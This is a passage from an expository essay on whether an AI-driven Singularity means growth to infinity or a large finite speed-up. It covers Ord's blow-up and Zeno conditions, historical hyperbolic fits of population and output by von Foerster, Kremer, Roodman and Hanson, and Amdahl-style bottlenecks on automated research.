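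Economists derive the exponent differently. In a standard model by Charles Jones, which Ord's paper adapts, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is therefore slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, making them more efficient has the same effect as hiring more researchers, and r becomes 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much the flow of ideas rises with more researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The curve reaches infinity if λ is larger than β, which can only be established by measurement. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation of this general kind, calibrated to trends in AI progress.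 In the simulation, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years.

### Ord's theorem: infinity needs ever-shorter rounds

The equations above treat improvement as continuous. For this case, Ord gives a test that works for any growth law, not only for powers of A. Let dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. Raising capability by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times, from the starting level all the way to infinity, gives the date of infinity:

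t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

If the total is finite, capability becomes infinite after that much time; otherwise, it never does. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For 0.05A² the total is 20 years, as before. For A log A the total is infinite, but it grows only as log(log A), which is still below 6 when A reaches 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Other laws that grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity, such as A log A log(log A), give triple and higher exponentials. Every power law that gives faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord shows that this isn't true of growth laws in general.

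AI improves in steps, though. A laboratory trains a system, uses it to help develop a successor, and can benefit only once the successor is ready. Even the howl of a microphone in front of a loudspeaker grows in steps, because the sound takes time to cross the gap between them. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second.

Suppose that capability in the worked example with r = 2 grows in yearly rounds, rising each year by 0.05A², where A is capability at the start of that year. At year 20, when the continuous curve reaches infinity, A is about 9.6. At year 25 it is about 2,070, and at year 28 it has 18 digits. A is always finite, because only a finite number of finite gains can happen before any given date. The thousandfold mark still arrives, a few years late, as capability gains about 2,800 times as much in the 24th year as in the first. So replacing continuous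 growth with yearly rounds, which is surely more realistic, removes the infinity but only postpones the Singularity in the bounded sense.

Infinity can return if the rounds get shorter. Writing T for the generation time (the length of a round) and ΔA for the gain in capability that the round brings, Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total (ΣT is finite);
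- the gains add up to an infinite total (ΣΔA is infinite).

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the paradox in which a runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter stretches. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so capability is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish in a finite time, and capability passes every level.

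Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly missing the other. Suppose that the nth round takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit, so capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, even if every round multiplies it by an enormous number. Now suppose that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter. All the rounds together then take about 101 years, and capability is infinite by the end of them even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

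The doubling time of capability cannot replace the generation time in this test. If each round takes a year and the gains grow fast enough, the average doubling time shrinks towards zero, but capability never becomes infinite. Solomonoff's scenario, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, does satisfy both conditions because each doubling is itself a round.

In another model, the length of the development cycle also limits growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, follows the effect of one small improvement in AI research ability. He defines a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, by comparing the research productivity that the improvement adds with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, the effect grows from one cycle to the next. Extra money and computing power speed up this growth, but the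 effect can never multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can at most double every six months.

### Infinities that would do no harm

Some measures of capability could go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord uses the mean time between failures to show that an infinity can come from the choice of scale. An AI system that succeeds at 99% of its tasks completes about 100 tasks for each failure. At 99.9% it completes about 1,000, and at 100% the number is infinite. Engineers rarely achieve perfect reliability, but no law of nature rules it out, and a graph of the success rate would just show a line reaching 100%.

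Ord sees a similar problem in the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete reliably. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

Physicists had the same difficulty with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates, whereas no change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre. Anyone who defines the Singularity by an infinity therefore has to say which quantity becomes infinite and why that quantity matters. Another reason reliability is a poor candidate is that greater reliability wouldn't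 necessarily make the next generation of AI arrive sooner.

### Ceilings, floors and phases

If capability itself can't grow to infinity, something has to stop it, most obviously a ceiling. Ord lists several. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, would lose games that no player could win from its position, and would fail to predict chaotic systems. The resources of a single solar system, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or gaps in the available training data might impose lower ceilings. Flaws in the AI that started the process might stall it even sooner.

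Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, the improvements probably run out quickly. If generations can't get shorter than some minimum and each one multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth eventually becomes exponential.

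In Ord's picture of an intelligence explosion, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential for a while. Once rounds are as short as they can be, growth continues at a steady and much faster exponential rate. Finally, capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

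Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's case can take less than a week. The first seven doublings still shorten on schedule, from two years to about 11 days, and the seventh ends 11 days before the date when growth would have reached infinity. The eighth would have taken under six days, but it and every later doubling take a week. The pace of growth therefore stays at about 104 times the starting pace. It never reaches 1,000 times the starting pace, which would require a doubling every 17.5 hours.

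In such a world, people could disagree about whether the Singularity had happened even if they all used the bounded definition with a threshold of a thousand. The process as a whole never runs a thousand times faster than it did at first, but the computers keep doubling in speed and pass a thousand times their original speed three weeks after the floor takes hold. The steady phase might also be brief. If computers could never exceed a million times their original speed, weekly doublings would reach that limit in about three months.

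In Burtsev's model, rising difficulty ends the explosion. Progress gets harder without bound as research nears the limit of what one approach to AI can achieve, so the reproduction number must fall below 1 before research reaches that limit. A new approach could raise the limit and start another phase.

Growth could also reverse. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which larger populations are disproportionately productive, which on its own would send growth to infinity at a finite date. But resources run out first, and the city then shrinks and eventually collapses unless an innovation lifts the limit. Each innovation delays collapse for less time than the last, so the city must innovate ever faster to survive.

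Randomness also affects when a growth curve reaches infinity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, added random noise to the equation with r = 2 and the same k = 0.05 as in the worked example. In his simulations, the explosion came anywhere from about 25 to 200 periods after the start, and in some runs it had not come when the simulation ended at 200 periods. He also found that strong noise can make a curve on its way to infinity look exponential.

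### Szabo's objection: every such curve becomes an S-curve

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for proposing "smart contracts", thinks physics makes the idea incoherent. He accepts that computers can help improve computers, and that the resulting growth may look exponential or faster for a time. But under known physics, the number of particles within reach limits how much information anyone can process, and that number can grow at most as the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere. Unless somebody discovers new physics, every such growth curve must eventually flatten into an S-curve.

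This argument against a literal infinity is hard to answer, and most people who build these models don't try, since they don't expect one either. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth into an S-shaped curve long before the singularity, but they add that nobody knows at what point it will slow when AI automates AI research.

Szabo's argument shows that there is a ceiling, but not that it is low. By Sandberg's figures, physics allows a one-kilogram object with a radius of one metre to hold about 10^43 bits of information. A curve can meet the bounded definition with a far lower ceiling. In the example with r = 2, suppose that progress slows in proportion to the room left below a ceiling K, so that dA/dt = 0.05A²(1 − A/K). Capability then follows an S-curve. Progress is fastest when capability reaches two-thirds of the ceiling, at roughly 4K²/27 times the starting rate. A ceiling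 at 50 times the initial capability allows a peak of about 370 times the starting rate. A ceiling of about 82 is just enough for a thousand times, and a ceiling of 1,000 allows nearly 150,000 times.

Defenders of the infinite models reply that a model can be accurate for a long time without being accurate forever. Exponential growth describes a young animal population well even though the food will run out, and that limit doesn't make the model incoherent. Ord points out that a curve heading for infinity may fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability, because most of the climb comes at the end. Sandberg made a similar case against the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who had ruled out growth equations that produce infinite knowledge in a finite time because they considered that outcome impossible. He saw no reason to require a highly simplified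 model to be right for all time, since the infinity might just mark the point where some neglected factor takes over.

I think this reply works for the models but not for the unbounded definition. If the infinity only marks the point where an equation stops applying, the actual rise is large but finite, and someone still has to decide whether it was large enough to count as a Singularity.

### The case for defining the Singularity by divergence

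Kendiukhov makes the best argument for putting infinity in the definition anyway. He distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. The weak version depends on where human intelligence belongs on the scale, and people will place it differently. If AI improves exponentially and the gap between machine and human intelligence is large enough, the weak singularity might not come within any reasonable time. A quantity that goes to infinity passes every level, so people don't have to agree on a threshold and can't mistake a modest advance for the Singularity.

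The worked example supports this. With r = 2, progress passes a thousand times its starting rate and then a million times within about seven months, so two people who defined the Singularity by those thresholds would give similar dates for it.

Ord's paper contains a second argument for divergence, though he doesn't use it to define "Singularity". Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is a logarithm of playing strength, so their playing strength itself has grown roughly exponentially. A thousandfold gain in strength is only 1,200 Elo points, so any fixed multiple depends on the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, at the same date, so using divergence also avoids having to choose a scale.

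Defining the Singularity as growth without limit still requires choosing what to measure. Kendiukhov holds that whoever reaches the strong singularity has reached every other kind, but this follows only for quantities that rise together. An AI system with an infinite time between failures might still learn more slowly than a person.

He also concedes that AI can't become infinitely intelligent in practice, and treats the infinity as an approximation to an abrupt change of regime. He writes that the practical question is whether the explosion would be large enough to cause that change. Growth curves alone can't answer this, because someone also has to work out the threshold level of AI that would be enough.

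## Does the historical record show a curve to infinity or jumps by a fixed factor?

The best-known attempt to find a curve in real data growing to infinity used world population. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. On that curve, world population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food, so growth follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and then a larger population is safer, better supplied and faster-growing. The paper let the growth rate rise as some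 power of population and estimated the power from 24 figures, the earliest for the time of Christ. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is population and t is the year. Since the exponent is nearly 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In the notation of the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, r is 2.01. The typical error was about 7%, and the margin on the date was 5.5 years. By the paper's reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

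*Science News* ran the story under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). The paper was partly a joke, as its choice of Friday the 13th suggests. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date. The table compares the formula with the United Nations' mid-year estimates, in billions (the last is a projection).

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
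| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

Moving the date back by the full 5.5 years would still give about 31 billion people for 2026.

For three decades, though, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Slate Star Codex's *1960* says population left the hyperbola in 1961, which is too early for this formula. According to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. The formula implied only 1.7% for that year and didn't reach 2.1% until about 1980, when actual growth was already slowing. Total population fell below the formula's prediction in the 1990s. By 2019 the formula implied growth of about 13% a year, while actual growth was about 1%.

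Slate Star Codex gives two reasons for the failure. First, people can only reproduce so fast, whatever their technology, yet the formula has the population doubling in nine months when it is eighteen months from infinity. Second, growth slowed long before it came near that limit, because people began having fewer children than they could afford to feed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites United Nations figures showing that births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to bring the average family down to just over two children, and most of that fall has now happened.

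The paper presented its extrapolation as modest because it went only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true in years, but the formula gives fewer than five doublings between the year 1 and 1958, and infinitely many in the 69 years after that. A good fit up to 1958 is therefore weak evidence that the formula holds afterwards.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gives a better explanation of why population should have grown this way by combining two assumptions. The first is that ideas are "nonrival", meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so a larger population produces more ideas for everybody. The second, from Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can support, and any gain in output soon leads to more people instead of higher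 incomes.

If each person is equally likely to invent something useful, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Population keeps up with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is the case r = 2 again. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that in two of the regressions, the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.03 and 1.22, where exact proportionality would be 1.

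Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another for thousands of years. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's account of what Europeans found around 1500. The Old World, which had the most land, also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then mainland Australia. Tasmania lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. According to Collins's *More people, more ideas*, the last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

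There are only five cases, and the continents also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers. Still, the ranking matches what Kremer's theory predicts. It supports the feedback loop but gives little evidence of the loop's strength, which determines whether growth becomes infinite. Roodman describes an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology also drive each other. In Lee's equations both follow double exponentials, so neither ever becomes infinite.

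The loop also no longer turns extra output into extra people, as it did in the ancient period of Kremer's data, so population has stopped being a good measure of humanity's capacity to invent. Economic output might be a better measure, because a richer world can pay for more research even if it has fewer children.

### Roodman's infinity in 2047

DeLong (1998) made this approach possible by multiplying Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. This gave a series for gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from a million years ago to the present. Roodman built a similar series but preferred to start it in 10,000 BCE, partly because older figures rely even more on guesswork and partly because language had by then changed how ideas spread.

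Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman wrote an equation in which random shocks feed into later growth, so a plague can delay later growth and an early invention can bring it forward. In the preferred fit, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, which makes r about 1.55. Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

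Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. However, starting from output in 2019, the fitted equation gives a median date of 2047 for reaching infinity, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 of never reaching it. That last figure describes only the equation and is not an estimate of any real-world probability.

The date at which the curve reaches infinity depends on the data used. The full million-year series gives 2060, or 2041 if it includes only one observation per decade after 1950. With data ending in 2000, DeLong's series gives 2022, which has passed. Population alone gives 2175. The equation fails for income per person, since the typical simulated history becomes infinite by 6600 BCE.

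Roodman also tested whether each period was in line with forecasts from earlier data. When the equation was fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of such forecasts, while the figures since 1990 were unusually low. Random shocks shouldn't produce runs like these. In the post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, a substantial concession to the view that history moves in jumps.

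Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. Real innovations take time to spread, and this delay alone keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. In another simulation, economic growth used up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable and could go sharply up or down.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the past half-century has lagged well behind the long-run trend, which is the obvious objection to a curve to infinity. Roodman replies that economists have no good theory of why growth should be steady. Their standard models produce steady growth because they assume that technology improves at a steady rate. When investment in technology depends on output, as other investment does, growth generally explodes or dies away. The slowdown might then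 be a pause of a century or so, but a theory that allows for pauses of unknown length can't give a useful date.

### How good are the ancient numbers?

All of these fits rely on figures that nobody recorded at the time. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six long-run population datasets and calls their shared method "educated guess-work". Kremer and Roodman both used a population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky".

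The estimates aren't independent, because later scholars copied and adjusted earlier ones. The output figures also depend on the population figures. Where Roodman had no data on incomes before 1500, his series assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. DeLong inferred ancient incomes from population growth. His method gives a substantial rise over the first millennium, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people and McEvedy and Jones estimate 170 million, so the 7% error in *Doomsday* partly reflects which estimates were available in 1960.

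Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not analysed, and the best-grounded ones were, if anything, slightly at odds with a hyperbola. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend that had been building for ten thousand years.

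Garfinkel challenged Kremer's claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Disproving that claim wouldn't rule out a curve that goes to infinity, because a weaker effect also produces one as long as r is above 1. Roodman's estimate of r is well below Kremer's, but poor data make the weaker effect hard to establish as well.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended continuous acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the population estimate for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to make the growth rates before and after it meaningless. But he argued that discarding those figures removes some of the best evidence against the hyperbola, because growth between the years 1 and 1500 was slow. From 1500 onwards, where the data are better, growth accelerated over centuries, and a few separate exponentials fit it very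 badly. Christiano added that people believe in separate revolutions largely because of the same historical folklore that Garfinkel distrusts.

Roodman tested the effect of bad data using error margins from 1% for the year 2000 to 100% for 10,000 BCE. Raising or lowering every figure by its margin moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050, so the date is fairly robust to errors that all go in one direction. Errors that differ from one century to the next are a bigger problem, because they could hide a jump or create a false one.

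### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides much the same history into hunting, farming and industry, long periods of steady exponential growth that were each far faster than the one before. A new way of growing starts as a small sector inside the old economy and expands at its own faster pace. The whole economy speeds up once that sector dominates.

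The May 2000 version of the paper replaces older population figures in DeLong's series and fits the series in two ways. One fit adds four exponentials. The other, which Hanson prefers, combines three exponentials using a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Doubling time, preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
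| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The often-quoted 250-fold jump in growth at farming is consistent with both fits, which give 267 and 246. The 60-fold figure for industry has less support. It roughly matches the first fit, where growth became 57 times faster in two steps, but Hanson's preferred fit gives a 144-fold jump.

Both of Hanson's fits have an average error under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. This difference is not decisive, because each of Hanson's fits has eight adjustable parameters, whereas a hyperbola needs two or three, and extra parameters will always improve a fit to 54 uncertain data points. But Hanson's preferred version partly answers Christiano's objection about the centuries after 1500, because it makes the industrial transition very gradual.

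Science provides some evidence for a fast sector inside a slow economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists might drive the industrial mode.

A next jump of similar size would multiply the growth rate by between 57 and 267. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the doubling time would fall from 19 years to between four months and four weeks. Growth would then continue at that pace, with output finite at every date. This is much closer to the bounded definition than to the unbounded one, because each transition speeds up growth by a limited factor. One such jump would fall short of a thousandfold increase, though two would easily exceed it. The rate of discovery also need not rise by the same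 factor as economic growth.

### What two jumps can predict

Hanson's forecasts of the next mode's doubling time varied a good deal between 1998 and 2000, even though they were based on the same history. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The preferred fit of May 2000 gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "remarkably precise". By December 2000, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

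The May version's precision comes from having so few cases. There are two jumps between economies, and Hanson gets a third by counting the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as the growth mode before hunting. If we generously assume that the next jump is a random draw from the same distribution as the two economic ones, the chance that it falls between them is only one in three, because it is equally likely to be the smallest, middle or largest of the three. Including brains raises the chance that it falls within the known range to one in two. The calculation also assumes that another jump will happen, which two past jumps can't establish.

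The size of the farming jump depends on some of the worst data in the record. Hanson starts with about ten thousand people two million years ago, a number inferred from genetics. Roodman points out that this is only the breeding population, and the total could have been much larger. If the total was ten times larger, the hunting economy doubled about every 370,000 years, and the jump at farming was about 410-fold. Hanson's next figure, half a million people around 750,000 BCE, seems to contain an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the area by the density in the original source and got 9.65 million.

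Hanson tested the method by using only figures up to 1900 to predict growth by 2000. The four-exponential fit predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and the preferred fit predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred fit has also done badly since publication. It put the midpoint of the transition to industry in 2020, with the economy on its way to doubling every 6.3 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took three times as long. Slow recent growth is therefore a problem for Hanson's preferred model as well as for the hyperbola.

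Dates are even harder to predict. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did, the two fits give end dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on which earlier mode is used for comparison.

### Evidence for a multiple, and for infinity

The historical record contains examples of the kind of increase the bounded definition describes, which is large but finite. By Hanson's figures, world output now doubles more than ten thousand times as fast as it did under hunting, though this change took thousands of years and concerns output rather than discovery. Past observations can't include an infinite value, so the case for growth without limit must rest on the shape of the curve. Three of the dates at which such curves reach infinity, 2004, 2022 and 2026, have already passed without any such divergence.

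Roodman observes that jumps could also produce a singularity if Hanson's revolutions continued without end. If each growth mode lasted for ten doublings, and doubling times started at 15 years and fell to a hundredth of their previous length with each new mode, the first three modes would take 150 years, 18 months and five and a half days. The whole endless series would take less than 152 years. Hanson thought it "quite unreasonable" to expect an infinite series, and expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next transition. The historical figures have no bearing on that judgement about physics.

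Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats only one feature of the record as undisputed, which is that the period since the Industrial Revolution has been much shorter than earlier ones and has had dramatically faster growth. Either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain this. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that even someone who trusts neither explanation should assign some probability to another great acceleration, because growth has sped up so much before. This seems right, but it applies equally to both definitions.

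Better archaeological evidence might show whether growth was already accelerating before 1500. Otherwise, the two accounts will be easiest to tell apart during another acceleration, if one comes. On Hanson's account, the doubling time would drop and then hold steady. On Roodman's curve, leaving shocks aside, each doubling would take about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the fourth would take about a third as long as the first.

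## How large a speed-up of research is plausible?

Two past jumps in growth are too few to forecast the size of a third. The research process itself may be a better guide, especially the parts that stay slow however clever the researchers are.

The basic tool is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 to show how little extra processors help when part of a program has to run step by step. Suppose that a share q of the time a project takes cannot shrink, and that everything else goes s times faster. The whole project then runs

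1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

times faster. Even if s is infinite, the answer is only 1/q.

| Share that can't be hurried | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 1,000 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, no amount of intelligence can make the whole project more than ten times faster. If only a thousandth is fixed and everything else runs a thousand times faster, the whole runs about 500 times faster. For a full thousandfold speed-up, a project that now takes a year would have to finish in just under nine hours. If deliveries, test runs and committee meetings filled those nine hours, the thinking would have to take no time.

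Amdahl's law describes how soon a given piece of work finishes, but the multiplier is based on the number of findings per year, which a laboratory can also raise by running more projects at once. A thousand five-year clinical trials that start together produce a thousand results in the fifth year. Computer scientists call a similar point Gustafson's law: people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones faster. But a thousand trials need a thousand times the patients and equipment of one, and running them together doesn't help if each depends on the result of the one before. The 1/q limit is therefore strictest for long chains of discoveries.

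Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a higher limit on the speed-up. In this model, a research team has a fixed budget and can move money from tasks that AI makes cheap to tasks that AI can't do. A surplus of one kind of work can also partly make up for a shortage of another. With moderately strong bottlenecks, the limit is 1/q² instead of 1/q, where q is the share of today's spending that goes to the tasks left to people.

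Jones assumes that people account for two-thirds of research spending and that machines become infinitely good at whatever they do. On these assumptions, research could go at most 2.25 times faster if AI only perfected the work that machines already do, 4 times faster if it also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now perform, and 225 times faster if it took over 90% of them. A thousandfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 95% of human research tasks.

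These ceilings are generous in two ways. They assume that telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings improve without limit along with the computers. They also measure progress per dollar, which leaves out delays that more money cannot shorten, such as a five-year wait.

### What has to wait

Mathematical research involves the least waiting, because a faster mind completes each step of a proof sooner and nobody has to build anything. If people must understand a result before it counts as a discovery, the time they need to read it is the main delay that a faster mind can't shorten.

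Software comes next, since a test takes as long as the program takes to run. This can seriously delay AI research. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

Engineers also have to build things. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make robots more cheaply at a factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

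Research in biology and medicine is limited by the speed of processes in living things. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes at least five years, even if an AI system designed the drug in seconds. Suppose a drug spends six of its ten years of development in trials. Eliminating the other four years would make development only about 1.7 times as fast.

Some delays come from rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. If research ran a thousand times faster, 41 years' worth of progress would happen during that notice period. Legislators could shorten this delay, unlike delays set by biology, such as the time cells take to divide.

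The fixed share could still shrink. Better hypotheses mean fewer wasted experiments, and an accurate simulation can replace an experiment altogether. Genewein and colleagues mention both possibilities, but they think that nobody can simulate new organisms or complex weather precisely enough over long periods. Chemical reactions and the movement of heavy objects also take time, however fast an AI system thinks. It could propose a new law of physics in seconds, but gathering the evidence could take years.

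### A century of science in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in a 2024 essay that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years, a speed-up of 10 to 20 times. He pictured "a country of geniuses in a data center" and wrote that once intelligence was abundant, the physical world and human institutions would be among the limits on progress.

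*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reconstructs Amodei's estimate with Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific work is routine and AI can speed it up almost without limit, but the other 10% is a chain of insights that must come in order, science can go at most ten times faster. That fits the ten-year end of Amodei's range. The five-year end would require the slow share to be at most 5%. Liang did not measure the 10%, so the calculation shows that Amodei's figure is coherent but doesn't independently support it.

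MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They think AI is likely to drive a century of progress in less than a decade, and their argument starts from the supply of labour. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. Each year, better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three, and improvements after training add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these trends improve the best models as much as increasing training compute more than thirtyfold a year would.

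By one estimate, the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing over 500 times faster than that of people. This has little effect on the combined total while AI does a tiny part of the world's thinking. Once AI does about as much as people do, the combined total starts to grow at AI's pace.

This argument can hold even if much of the effort is wasted. Suppose again that findings grow only with the square root of labour. Ten times as many findings would then take a hundred times as much labour, which a workforce growing tenfold a year would supply two years after matching humanity's. A thousandfold speed-up would take a million times as much labour, so the workforce would have to keep growing at that rate for six years.

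MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is much less convincing about everything besides labour. They accept that research would speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Their figure of a century's progress in a decade is therefore a kind of average. They also say that it may be an understatement, and that the past millennium's achievements might be a better comparison. A millennium's progress in a decade would be a hundredfold speed-up, but they don't base their case on it.

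### AI research: ten times faster in 17 months

The most explicit calculation covers only AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, assume that AI systems do all of this research, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that only the software improves.

More efficient software has the same effect as more researchers, so in the economic model described earlier, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ − β). λ measures how strongly extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

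A has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, and nine doublings take 17 months. By then, AI research would make a year's worth of today's progress every five weeks.

This calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the huge workforce that full automation would create. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could already do the work of about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems were as good as human experts and cost as much to run as they do now.

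In other respects it is optimistic, because it assumes that there are no other obstacles. Five weeks is less than half the length of a three-month training run, so companies would have to train models much faster or make most of their gains by improving models they had already trained. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

If the same equation held indefinitely, the software would become infinitely good after 19 months. About half a day before that, progress would pass a thousand times its starting rate, and the software would be some 50 million times better than at the start and doubling in quality every few hours. Chan and colleagues don't predict this, and they write that physical limits must eventually end the acceleration. A tenfold speed-up requires software only about 370 times better than at the start, an improvement that would take a little over three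 years at today's pace.

### How fast do ideas run out?

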